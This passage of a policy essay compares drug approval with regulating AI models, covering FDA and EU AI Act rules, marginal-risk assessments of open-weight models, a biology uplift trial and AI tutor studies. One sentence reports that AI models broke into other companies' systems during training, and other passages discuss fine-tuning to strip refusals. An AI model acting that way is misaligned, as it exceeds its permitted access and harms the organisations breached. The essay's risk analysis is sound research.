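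The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). One came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the Chamber supports judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be, but objects to calling tools "devices" when they fall outside the legal definition. The two measures are sensible for a product like Nolla's, but they can't replace a stated use, because nobody can tell how serious a wrong output would be without knowing what somebody will use it for.

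For now, the FDA distinguishes between the application and the model. In a summary for one of its advisory committees, the agency notes that products with generative AI may send queries to models "that are not themselves medical devices". So it could require evidence from a company that sells a diagnostic app but not from the developer of the model that writes the diagnoses. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so few companies have tested this arrangement.

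British regulators have looked at the alternative of judging a chatbot by what it does. In February 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop where people from companies, health services, universities and patient groups discussed a product that writes up doctors' consultations and a health coach whose maker wanted it to explain blood tests. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which does not represent the agency's policy, reports that participants thought a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" was not enough to keep a product outside device law. They wanted that to depend on the product's actual functions and risks.

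That principle is difficult to apply. Participants felt that a chatbot that tells someone "You have this disease" was probably a medical device, but that "You may have this disease" left the decision to the user. A frightened person might well act the same way on either sentence. Participants also noticed that whether advice is medical can depend on who reads it. Walking 10,000 steps a day is ordinary lifestyle advice for most people, but arguably medical advice for a patient on obesity medication.

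Judging by function would also make nearly every capable general-purpose model a medical device, because nearly all of them can diagnose a rash. Each developer would then need evidence for thousands of conditions.

The participants also saw a problem for companies that submit to regulation. If a regulated chatbot refuses questions outside its purpose, people may turn to a general one that answers them. They therefore recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice. The provider of a hosted model could make this change, but people who have no doctor to ask would lose that advice. The developer of an open-weight model could train it to refuse, but users could reverse that training, and older copies wouldn't change.

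### The EU AI Act and intended purpose

European lawmakers faced the same difficulty while writing the EU AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by *intended purpose*, the use that a provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Systems for ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan were high-risk, for example, and their providers had to assess them against the Act's requirements before putting them on the market. Carpenter and Ezell treat such assessments as a control on market entry distinct from drug-style approval.

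General-purpose models didn't fit rules based on a developer's stated purpose. A developer that named no high-risk purpose would have had few duties, and a small firm that built a hiring tool on the model would have had to answer for training data it had never seen. Classing every general-purpose model as high-risk would have been little better, because the developer would have had to prepare for hiring, lending, policing and every other listed use at once.

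The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, still regulates applications by their intended purpose and adds separate duties for general-purpose models. Developers must document the model, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses *systemic risk*. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, protect them against theft, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

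The computing threshold is easy to check and needs no list of uses, but it measures the size of the training effort, not how the model can affect people. Carpenter and Ezell mention critics who think such definitions cover some models they shouldn't and miss others they should cover.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act address when a modified model becomes a new one. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This threshold is not very reassuring, because removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that power. But a company that turns a general-purpose system into a hiring tool takes on the duties for high-risk systems, regardless of how much computing power it used.

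The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. It also proposed postponing the rules for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to as late as August 2028.

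The Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before release or to weigh its benefits against its risks. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but such an order would do little once the weights are public.

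## Defining risk by named harms and existing alternatives

Many researchers and developers start from particular harms rather than a computing threshold like the EU's. They choose a harmful task, such as breaking into a company's network, and decide who might attempt it and what that person could already do without the new model. Then they estimate how much the model helps. This method is the most developed substitute for a drug's indication, although it deals only with risk.

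### Six steps for one kind of misuse

The approach comes largely from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who wanted to know whether open-weight models make misuse worse than it already is. They adapted methods from computer security into six steps, which an assessor repeats for each kind of misuse:

1. Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that would be. A lone hacker has different methods and resources from a government agency.
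2. Describe how much of this harm people already suffer without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, or laws against distributing certain images.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm, given those existing risks and defences.
5. Consider how easily people could strengthen the defences, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

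The fourth step yields the marginal risk, which depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. Suppose that out of 100 people who try to break into a small firm's network, 5 succeed using the internet alone, 8 with an older open-weight model and 10 with a new one. The new model adds 5 successes compared with the internet alone, but only 2 compared with the older model. A developer deciding whether to publish the new model would naturally use the smaller figure, since the older model will remain available. However, small additions from successive releases can add up.

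Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples, with opposite results. One was the use of AI to find security flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find and repair flaws before anyone exploited them. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated the search with an open-weight model. They judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers.

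The other example was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made these with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. But open-weight image models let people without editing skills make them much more easily, using versions adapted to depict a particular person. Some of the models could run on a phone, so preventing their spread was no longer realistic. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and thought it more practical to act against the adapted models and the distribution of the images.

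The low rating for software flaws now looks dated. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites early expert polling suggesting that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems during training. Kapoor and colleagues expected such changes and recommended repeating the assessment as models and defences develop.

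They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of the studies incomplete. The incomplete studies weren't necessarily wrong, but they couldn't show by themselves that open-weight models had increased the risk. These gaps also helped explain why researchers disagreed so sharply. Some had shown that a model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, while others had pointed out that the same information was already on the internet.

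Zhang complains that developers leave their assumptions about attackers vague, and proposes that they specify six attributes before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would make it harder to adjust the imagined attacker afterwards to suit the results.

Zhang also notes that researchers often struggle to agree on a baseline. One approach, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), is to first estimate the risk without AI from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgment, and then estimate how much AI adds. The method has to change for the risk of an AI system escaping human control, which has no equivalent without AI to use as a baseline.

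### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI took a similar approach before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) says that other developers had mostly reported how often their open-weight models refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates show little about what people could do with a model after modifying it, so OpenAI's researchers made versions of gpt-oss that were as capable as they could make them in biology and in hacking, and tested those as well as the original.

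They assumed the attacker was a skilled team with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. For biology, they compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's hosted model o3. For hacking, they compared it only with o3.

| Tests | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Modified gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models |
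|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's own tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| Biology, tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking | Worse on all tests where the models scored | Not compared |

On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. The modified version still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In the hacking tests, none of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly expand what people could do in biology but would not expand it substantially. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

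OpenAI enhanced its own model but not the other open-weight models. This probably exaggerated the difference between them, so the true marginal risk may have been even smaller. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. The biology tests used a version of o3 that did not refuse dangerous requests, to represent what someone might get by tricking the ordinary version. But OpenAI can close the accounts of people who try this, so a hosted model and an open-weight one with the same score can pose different risks.

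Wallace and colleagues also used o3 as an absolute limit. OpenAI had judged that o3 could not give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, so a weaker model should be below that level too. The researchers recommend considering such absolute limits alongside marginal risk. They warn that their results are noisy and that most of the tests used harmless tasks related to the dangerous ones.

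### A randomized trial with novices

Test scores are an indirect endpoint, since a model can answer questions about laboratory work without helping anyone do it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured that help more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a laboratory for eight weeks, gave about half access to leading AI models, and compared how much each group accomplished.

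The trial had nearly all the parts of a drug trial:

| Part of a drug trial | Equivalent in the novice trial |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of practice in the relevant laboratory methods |
| Treatment | The internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
| Comparator | The internet alone, with AI tools blocked |
| Random assignment | 77 people with AI and 76 without, assigned by an independent statistician |
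| Main endpoint | Completing three core tasks |
| Blinding | The people judging the results didn't know who had used AI, though the participants did |
| Advance registration | The researchers registered the trial before it began and the plan for analysing it before they knew who was in which group |

The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a type of virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Together, these tasks resembled the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had safety training and a short course on using AI, but no training in the laboratory methods. They had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

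Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI may have helped with growing cells, which 68.8% of the AI group managed, compared with 55.3% of the others, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier.

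When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. So the models may have helped people start and make progress without helping them finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI lost some faith in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

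The trial cannot rule out that the models added risk. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had little power to detect a difference. The estimated ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

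Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end of that range suggests a limit on how much the models helped, which is useful to a regulator, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

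Drug researchers face a similar problem when they want to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one. A small trial can easily miss a real difference, so they need one large enough to exclude a difference of a size they specify in advance. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect an improvement. A regulator who wanted to rule out a dangerous improvement would have to decide how much help was too much and probably recruit many more people.

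The trial's population and endpoint also differ from those of a real attack. Drug trials enroll patients who have the disease, but none of the participants in this trial were trying to make a weapon. A real attacker might have more experience, spend years on the project and work with others, but would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the researchers did for their participants. Hong and colleagues say their results shouldn't be used as a worst-case estimate.

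### What developers say about newer models

The trial began with models available in June 2025 and added two newer ones in its last weeks. Even in 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report* (2026). In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The company added that ruling out the next level of danger with existing methods might soon be difficult or impossible.

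None of these companies had shown that its model would help someone build a weapon, but they took precautions because they had been unable to rule it out. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If he is right, a regulator who demanded proof of safety would never approve a sufficiently capable model, whatever its benefits.

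The trial may still be informative about open-weight models. The developers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests, so participants used the hosted models roughly as someone could run an open-weight model at home. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best hosted ones. By that estimate, people could download models in mid-2026 that are about as capable as most of those in the trial. The results are probably more relevant to those models than to the ones developers are now deciding whether to publish.

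### Stricter thresholds for open weights

In November 2026, two Chinese organisations, Concordia AI and Z.AI, proposed a way to base release decisions on evidence about named harms. Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI develops the open-weight GLM models. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) starts from lists of unacceptable outcomes in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, then sets out four things to consider.

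The *deployment environment* is where people use the model and what controls apply there. For open weights, this could be a hospital with its own safety staff or an unsupervised private computer.

The *threat source* is whatever could trigger the harm, whether an attacker or an accident. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse open weights into four tiers: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of an AI company. A team in an upper tier can remove a model's safeguards and share the modified model, so an ordinary user may not need special skill to misuse it.

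The *enabling capability* is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. For open weights, Tse and colleagues want developers to assess how capable a well-resourced attacker could make the model by modifying it, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

*Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Better cybersecurity increases it, as do checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Publishing a model can also help, because defenders can adapt the model and run it on their own systems.

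The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that danger a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds what society can absorb. Developers then place the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Judgment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from modified versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of reported problems |
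| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with protective measures | Restrict access or release the model in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm | Suspend or postpone release |

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as reaching these thresholds at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. A developer who publishes weights gives up the controls a hosting provider has and makes the model available to all four tiers of user at once. A capability that is acceptable in a hosted model may therefore be too dangerous to publish.

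This reasoning is persuasive, but Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the thresholds should be. They recommend an overall judgment instead of a formula, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. They also say that a model can be above or below the threshold depending on the resilience of the society that receives it, but published weights reach every society at once. A developer would have to base the decision on the least prepared society, or accept that some countries will face more danger than they can absorb.

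Tse and colleagues base the amount of testing on marginal risk. They want the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for a model more capable than the best hosted models, standardized tests for one that matches them, and only lighter checks for one well below them. They also advise developers to repeat the relevant tests after a material change in the training data, the training method or the tools a model can use.

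### What triggers testing in the United States

The US government chose a narrower trigger: hacking ability. The executive order of June 2026 gave a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

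Some developers have separate voluntary agreements with CAISI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes these agreements as covering biological and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity. So the government may test a model for biological dangers, but those dangers don't trigger a review under the order.

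On 4 August 2026, the White House showed leading AI companies the framework for carrying out the order. Xinhua, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that it applies only to closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities. American open-weight models are exempt, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports, but they may face review later if their capabilities jump. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the industry the same day that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

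One can defend the exemption on the ground that a model well below the best hosted ones adds little risk. But it is hard to reconcile with the argument for stricter thresholds, because the government examines only the models that a provider can still withdraw. A later review would also come too late for any weights already published. The framework covers only American models, so it wouldn't apply to any of the three open-weight models that OpenAI used for comparison.

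Outsiders can't check how the trigger works. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Xinhua notes that companies and the White House may disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

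Most later changes have concerned who supervises testing and how companies govern themselves. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. It is unclear whether the administration has decided to include open-weight models.

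### Harms that nobody named

An assessor who starts from a list of harms can miss whatever isn't on it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover risks nobody has thought of yet. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They think developers' safety policies concentrate on catastrophes such as biological attacks and neglect harms that build up gradually, such as large-scale discrimination or damage to democracy.

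They respond by adding discrimination and economic disruption to the usual list of dangers, and they recommend looking for more through open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of harms. They also want wide safety margins, and would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds now than wait for complete knowledge.

This answers the complaint about neglected harms fairly well. For discrimination in hiring, for example, the obvious comparator is human recruiters' decisions. It works less well for harms nobody foresees, since testers can explore only so much before release. Drug reviewers miss harms too, as they did with natalizumab, but its maker could withdraw the drug.

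Tse and colleagues deliberately leave out two large categories, loss of human control over AI and systemic risks to society. They say there is no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases these risks more than releasing it in hosted form does. That may be a good reason to ignore them when choosing between publishing a model and hosting it, but not when deciding whether to release the model at all.

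### The missing benefit side

For the harms it covers, the approach supplies much of what a drug reviewer gets from an indication. The novice trial had a defined task, population and comparator. With enough such trials, a regulator could estimate several of the negative terms in the weighted sum used for drugs. The regulator still couldn't estimate the positive terms, because nobody has specified which beneficial tasks to count, who would perform them or what those people would use instead.

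Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions. It has no way to weigh the marginal benefits of publishing a model against its marginal risks, or to count what people lose if the developer doesn't publish. Tse and colleagues tell developers to weigh the added risk against benefits such as cheaper research, better privacy and models for neglected languages, but their three zones depend only on risk.

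The omission also affects whether researchers interpret a result as a risk or a benefit. In the novice trial, growing cells was a step towards making a virus, so the AI group's 13.5-point higher success rate counted as a possible danger. A university training biologists would have counted it as a benefit.

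## Measuring benefit from actual uses

A regulator who can't list a model's beneficial uses in advance might be able to count them after its release. Developers have already released hundreds of models, and researchers can look at what people do with them. Drug researchers did something similar with Quebec's prescription records. To estimate a model's benefit this way, researchers would need to know what people use it for, how well it works for them, and what they would have done without it.

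### What people ask hosted models

Providers of hosted models know a lot about use because every request passes through their servers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) tracked OpenAI's consumer chatbot from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The researchers used software to sort conversations by topic. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the number of conversations as 1.5 million. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80%, and programming a small share. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total.

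Anthropic (2026) publishes a regular Economic Index on how people use its Claude models. The June 2026 edition sorted conversations by what Claude produced, most commonly explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

These studies describe what people ask AI models to do but don't measure whether the answers help. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT creates economic value by supporting decisions, which is plausible, but counting topics can't show whether anyone made better decisions. Anthropic comes closer to measuring value by matching each work conversation to the occupation that usually does the task and looking up that occupation's median wage. But a wage is the price of a person's time, so a useless report for a marketing manager would count as much as a good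 one. The method also assigns no value to personal conversations.

How often people use a model for a task is also a poor measure of how important the task is. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a study of 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. Data analysis was the most common activity, at 33.7% of ordinary Claude sessions, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed thought coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results.

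Outsiders can seldom check or extend this work. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few companies hold most of the data and often publish research on their own questions. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies, which it then ran on its data. A regulator could require every large provider to do something similar, but not a developer that has published its weights and has no usage data.

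### What open models leave unrecorded

The best public data on how people use open-weight models come from OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests to hundreds of open and closed models. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (*State of AI*, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models read and write. They work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens. More than half of the open-weight tokens were for role-play, such as interactive stories and games, and another 15 to 20% were for programming. Aubakirova and colleagues think role-players like open models partly because these models have fewer content filters.

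A drug reviewer would be cautious with these figures. Tokens measure the amount of text, so one programmer who submits a lot of code can outweigh hundreds of people translating letters. OpenRouter also classified only about 0.25% of requests, from users who had agreed to share data in return for a lower price. People with confidential material probably declined.

More importantly, OpenRouter's data leave out models that people run on their own machines. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that people mostly do this with small models, whose total use may have grown even while their share on OpenRouter fell. Download counts, such as the millions a month for gpt-oss-120b, don't measure this use either, because a company might download a model once for thousands of employees, while an automated test might download the same file every night.

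The missing uses also probably differ from the recorded ones. Hospitals with confidential records, people without reliable internet access, and fraudsters all have reason to avoid hosted models, so open weights often make the most difference, whether beneficial or harmful, for private users.

Suppose 900 people use an open model through a hosting service and would otherwise have used an equally good closed one, while 100 hospital clerks run it privately and each save five hours a month. The hosting service's usage data would cover 90% of the users but none of the 500 hours saved each month. A survey of hospitals could measure some of that benefit, but a survey of fraudsters is less likely to succeed. Surveys would therefore tend to capture a larger share of the benefit than of the harm, making open weights look better than they are.

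### Three trials of AI tutors

Even complete usage records would not show whether the model helped. Education is a useful test case because schools already measure learning and researchers can randomly assign classes. Three trials reported in 2026 gave very different results. Their effects are measured in *standard deviations*, meaning the difference between the average scores with and without AI, divided by a measure of how widely students' scores vary.

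Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned half of the mathematics classrooms in each school and grade to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions. Teachers planned the lessons and led a class discussion after students worked with Gemini in pairs. After using Gemini in half their lessons for eight weeks, these classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others on a test run by an outside organisation. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most.

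Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years. In each school they randomly chose one or two of the three grades, and students in those grades who had fallen behind in mathematics practised on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what one would expect from Khan Academy without the tutor. Students mostly ignored Khanmigo. The typical student sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

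The University of Maryland's provost wanted a study before giving an AI assistant to all 40,000 students, Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results*. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a difference that fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Students with access also took part much less in online activities such as discussions and quizzes.

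| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Ages 13 and over, whole classes | Ages roughly 11 to 14, behind in mathematics | Undergraduates in many subjects |
| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Small-group teaching and other practice software | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Actual use | About 15 hours per classroom | Most students tried the tutor but seldom used it | About 15% of students used it at least once |
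| Outcome | Mathematics test | Mathematics test | Final course grade |
| Effect (standard deviations) | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 in sections of the same course |

The low use in Maryland makes the result hard to interpret. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that a tool so few students used could hardly have caused such a large loss. A rough calculation supports him. If the average loss of 0.29 standard deviations across all courses came entirely from the 15% of students who used the assistant, their grades must have fallen by about 1.9 standard deviations, a very large drop. Merely offering an assistant might have changed how instructors taught or how students studied, but with only 30 instructors, the two groups may also have differed by chance. Bartanen adds that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant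 in tutoring mode, while the rest left it set to answer questions directly.

Averaging the three effects would be a mistake, because a standard deviation in one group of students isn't the same amount of learning as in another, and a course grade can depend on things that a mathematics test doesn't measure. The comparison groups also differed, because students in Tennessee who didn't get Khanmigo often had other practice software, which left less room for an AI tutor to improve on their results.

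Other experiments suggest that AI's effect on learning depends heavily on how teachers set it up. Oreopoulos and Low cite one in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version restricted to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students in 55 science and mathematics classes, where instructors built AI tools to suit their own courses. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), which reports a smaller experiment on mathematics practice, likewise concludes that a tutor's value depends on a structure that makes students learn from their mistakes.

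Even "tutoring" is too broad a use for a single benefit figure. A developer who publishes a model's weights doesn't supply the lesson plan and can't stop a student from turning off the tutoring restrictions.

### The benefit of open weights over hosted ones

All three trials used hosted models, so even a reliable positive result wouldn't be an argument for publishing weights. The case for publishing depends on the benefit that open weights add beyond hosted models, which can be much smaller. Suppose a hosted tutor raises scores by 0.20 standard deviations in schools with a good internet connection, and an open model raises them by 0.15 in any school. Students in connected schools would learn nothing extra from the open model, though their schools might save money. Schools without a connection would gain the full 0.15 if their computers could run it. If one school in ten has no connection,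 the average gain across all schools is 0.015, a tenth of the gain that would be measured in a trial of the open model.

Privacy and offline use can be very valuable to a few people and worth little to everyone else. The benefit of local adaptation is easier to test. A team could fine-tune an open model for a language that large developers neglect, then have speakers compare its translations with those of the best hosted model. If the speakers prefer the hosted model's translations, the benefit of adaptation is at most a lower price.

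Researchers have the clearest need for the weights themselves. Tse and colleagues note that some research on how models work internally requires direct access to their parameters. Published weights also let others repeat an experiment on the same model. During the Sierra Leone trial, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro, so anyone repeating it exactly would need Google to keep both available.

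Scientific papers are a public record of this kind of use. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) found that among papers using a single family of models, the share using open-weight ones reached 44.0% in 2026. Recent growth came from Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, while use of the Western Llama and Mistral families declined. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model. This is good evidence that scientists want open models, but some may have chosen one because it was cheap or easy to get, when a hosted model would have worked just as well.

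### What open models might save

Lower prices are the benefit that economists can most easily measure in dollars. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer a published model, and that competition among these companies pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Companies that sell closed models may also have to cut their prices to keep customers. That would save money for people who never use an open model, and records of open-model use would not include those savings.

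Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, used OpenRouter data to estimate how much more people could save by switching to open models. Closed models handled about 80% of tokens, although they cost around six times as much as open ones on average. Nagle and Yue looked for cases where users paid for a closed model when a cheaper open one performed better on standard tests. They calculated that moving this demand to the open models would cut average prices by more than 70%. Extrapolated to the whole market, the additional savings would be about $25 billion in 2025.

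The $25 billion is an estimate of savings that people did not make. Some probably had good reasons not to switch, since a model can do better on standard tests but worse on a company's own work, and switching takes time. The Manhattan Institute, which favours more open releases, cites tests in which Chinese open models were much easier to manipulate than American ones. OpenRouter's customers may also differ from the rest of the market, where many companies buy directly from a developer under long contracts. Much of the $25 billion would be a transfer from AI companies to their customers, so society would gain less than that. The figure also covers all open models together, while a developer deciding whether to publish one more would need to know how much that model adds to the savings already available.

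Amazon gave a more specific comparison when it released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on what happens when the code is wrong. Suppose each attempt costs $1 with Opus and 10 cents with Ergo. Over 100 tasks, Ergo saves $90 but fails 20 more times than Opus. If nobody notices the failures and each does more than $4.50 of damage, Ergo costs more overall. But a firm with automatic checks that catch every failure could try Ergo first and send the 35 failed tasks to Opus. It would pay $45 instead of $100 and complete at least as many tasks as with Opus alone.

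Ergo's marginal benefit also depends on what other open models are available. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests, and Amazon presents Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models. Ergo probably adds the most benefit for customers who can't or won't use a Chinese model.

### Uses nobody foresaw

Records of past use leave out uses people discover later, such as treating cancer with thalidomide. People can experiment with a general-purpose model in far more ways than with a drug, and open weights let them change the model itself as well as its instructions.

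The case for counting these future uses is that leaving them out values them at zero, which is almost certainly too low. People can abandon ideas that fail and copy those that work. Suppose ten firms each spend $10,000 adapting a model, nine get nothing, and one creates something worth $500,000. Together they come out $400,000 ahead. But a reviewer would have been right to expect any one of the plans to fail, so a regulator who required evidence for each use beforehand would have stopped all ten.

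The objection to counting undiscovered uses as a benefit is that nobody can test the claim before release. Every developer could make the same claim, so a regulator couldn't use it to decide which models to approve. Drug companies get no credit for diseases their drug might someday treat. People can also discover new uses with a hosted model, so only discoveries that require the weights count in favour of publishing them. Some unexpected uses are also harmful, and although people give up on helpful ideas that don't work, they may continue with harmful ones that make them money.

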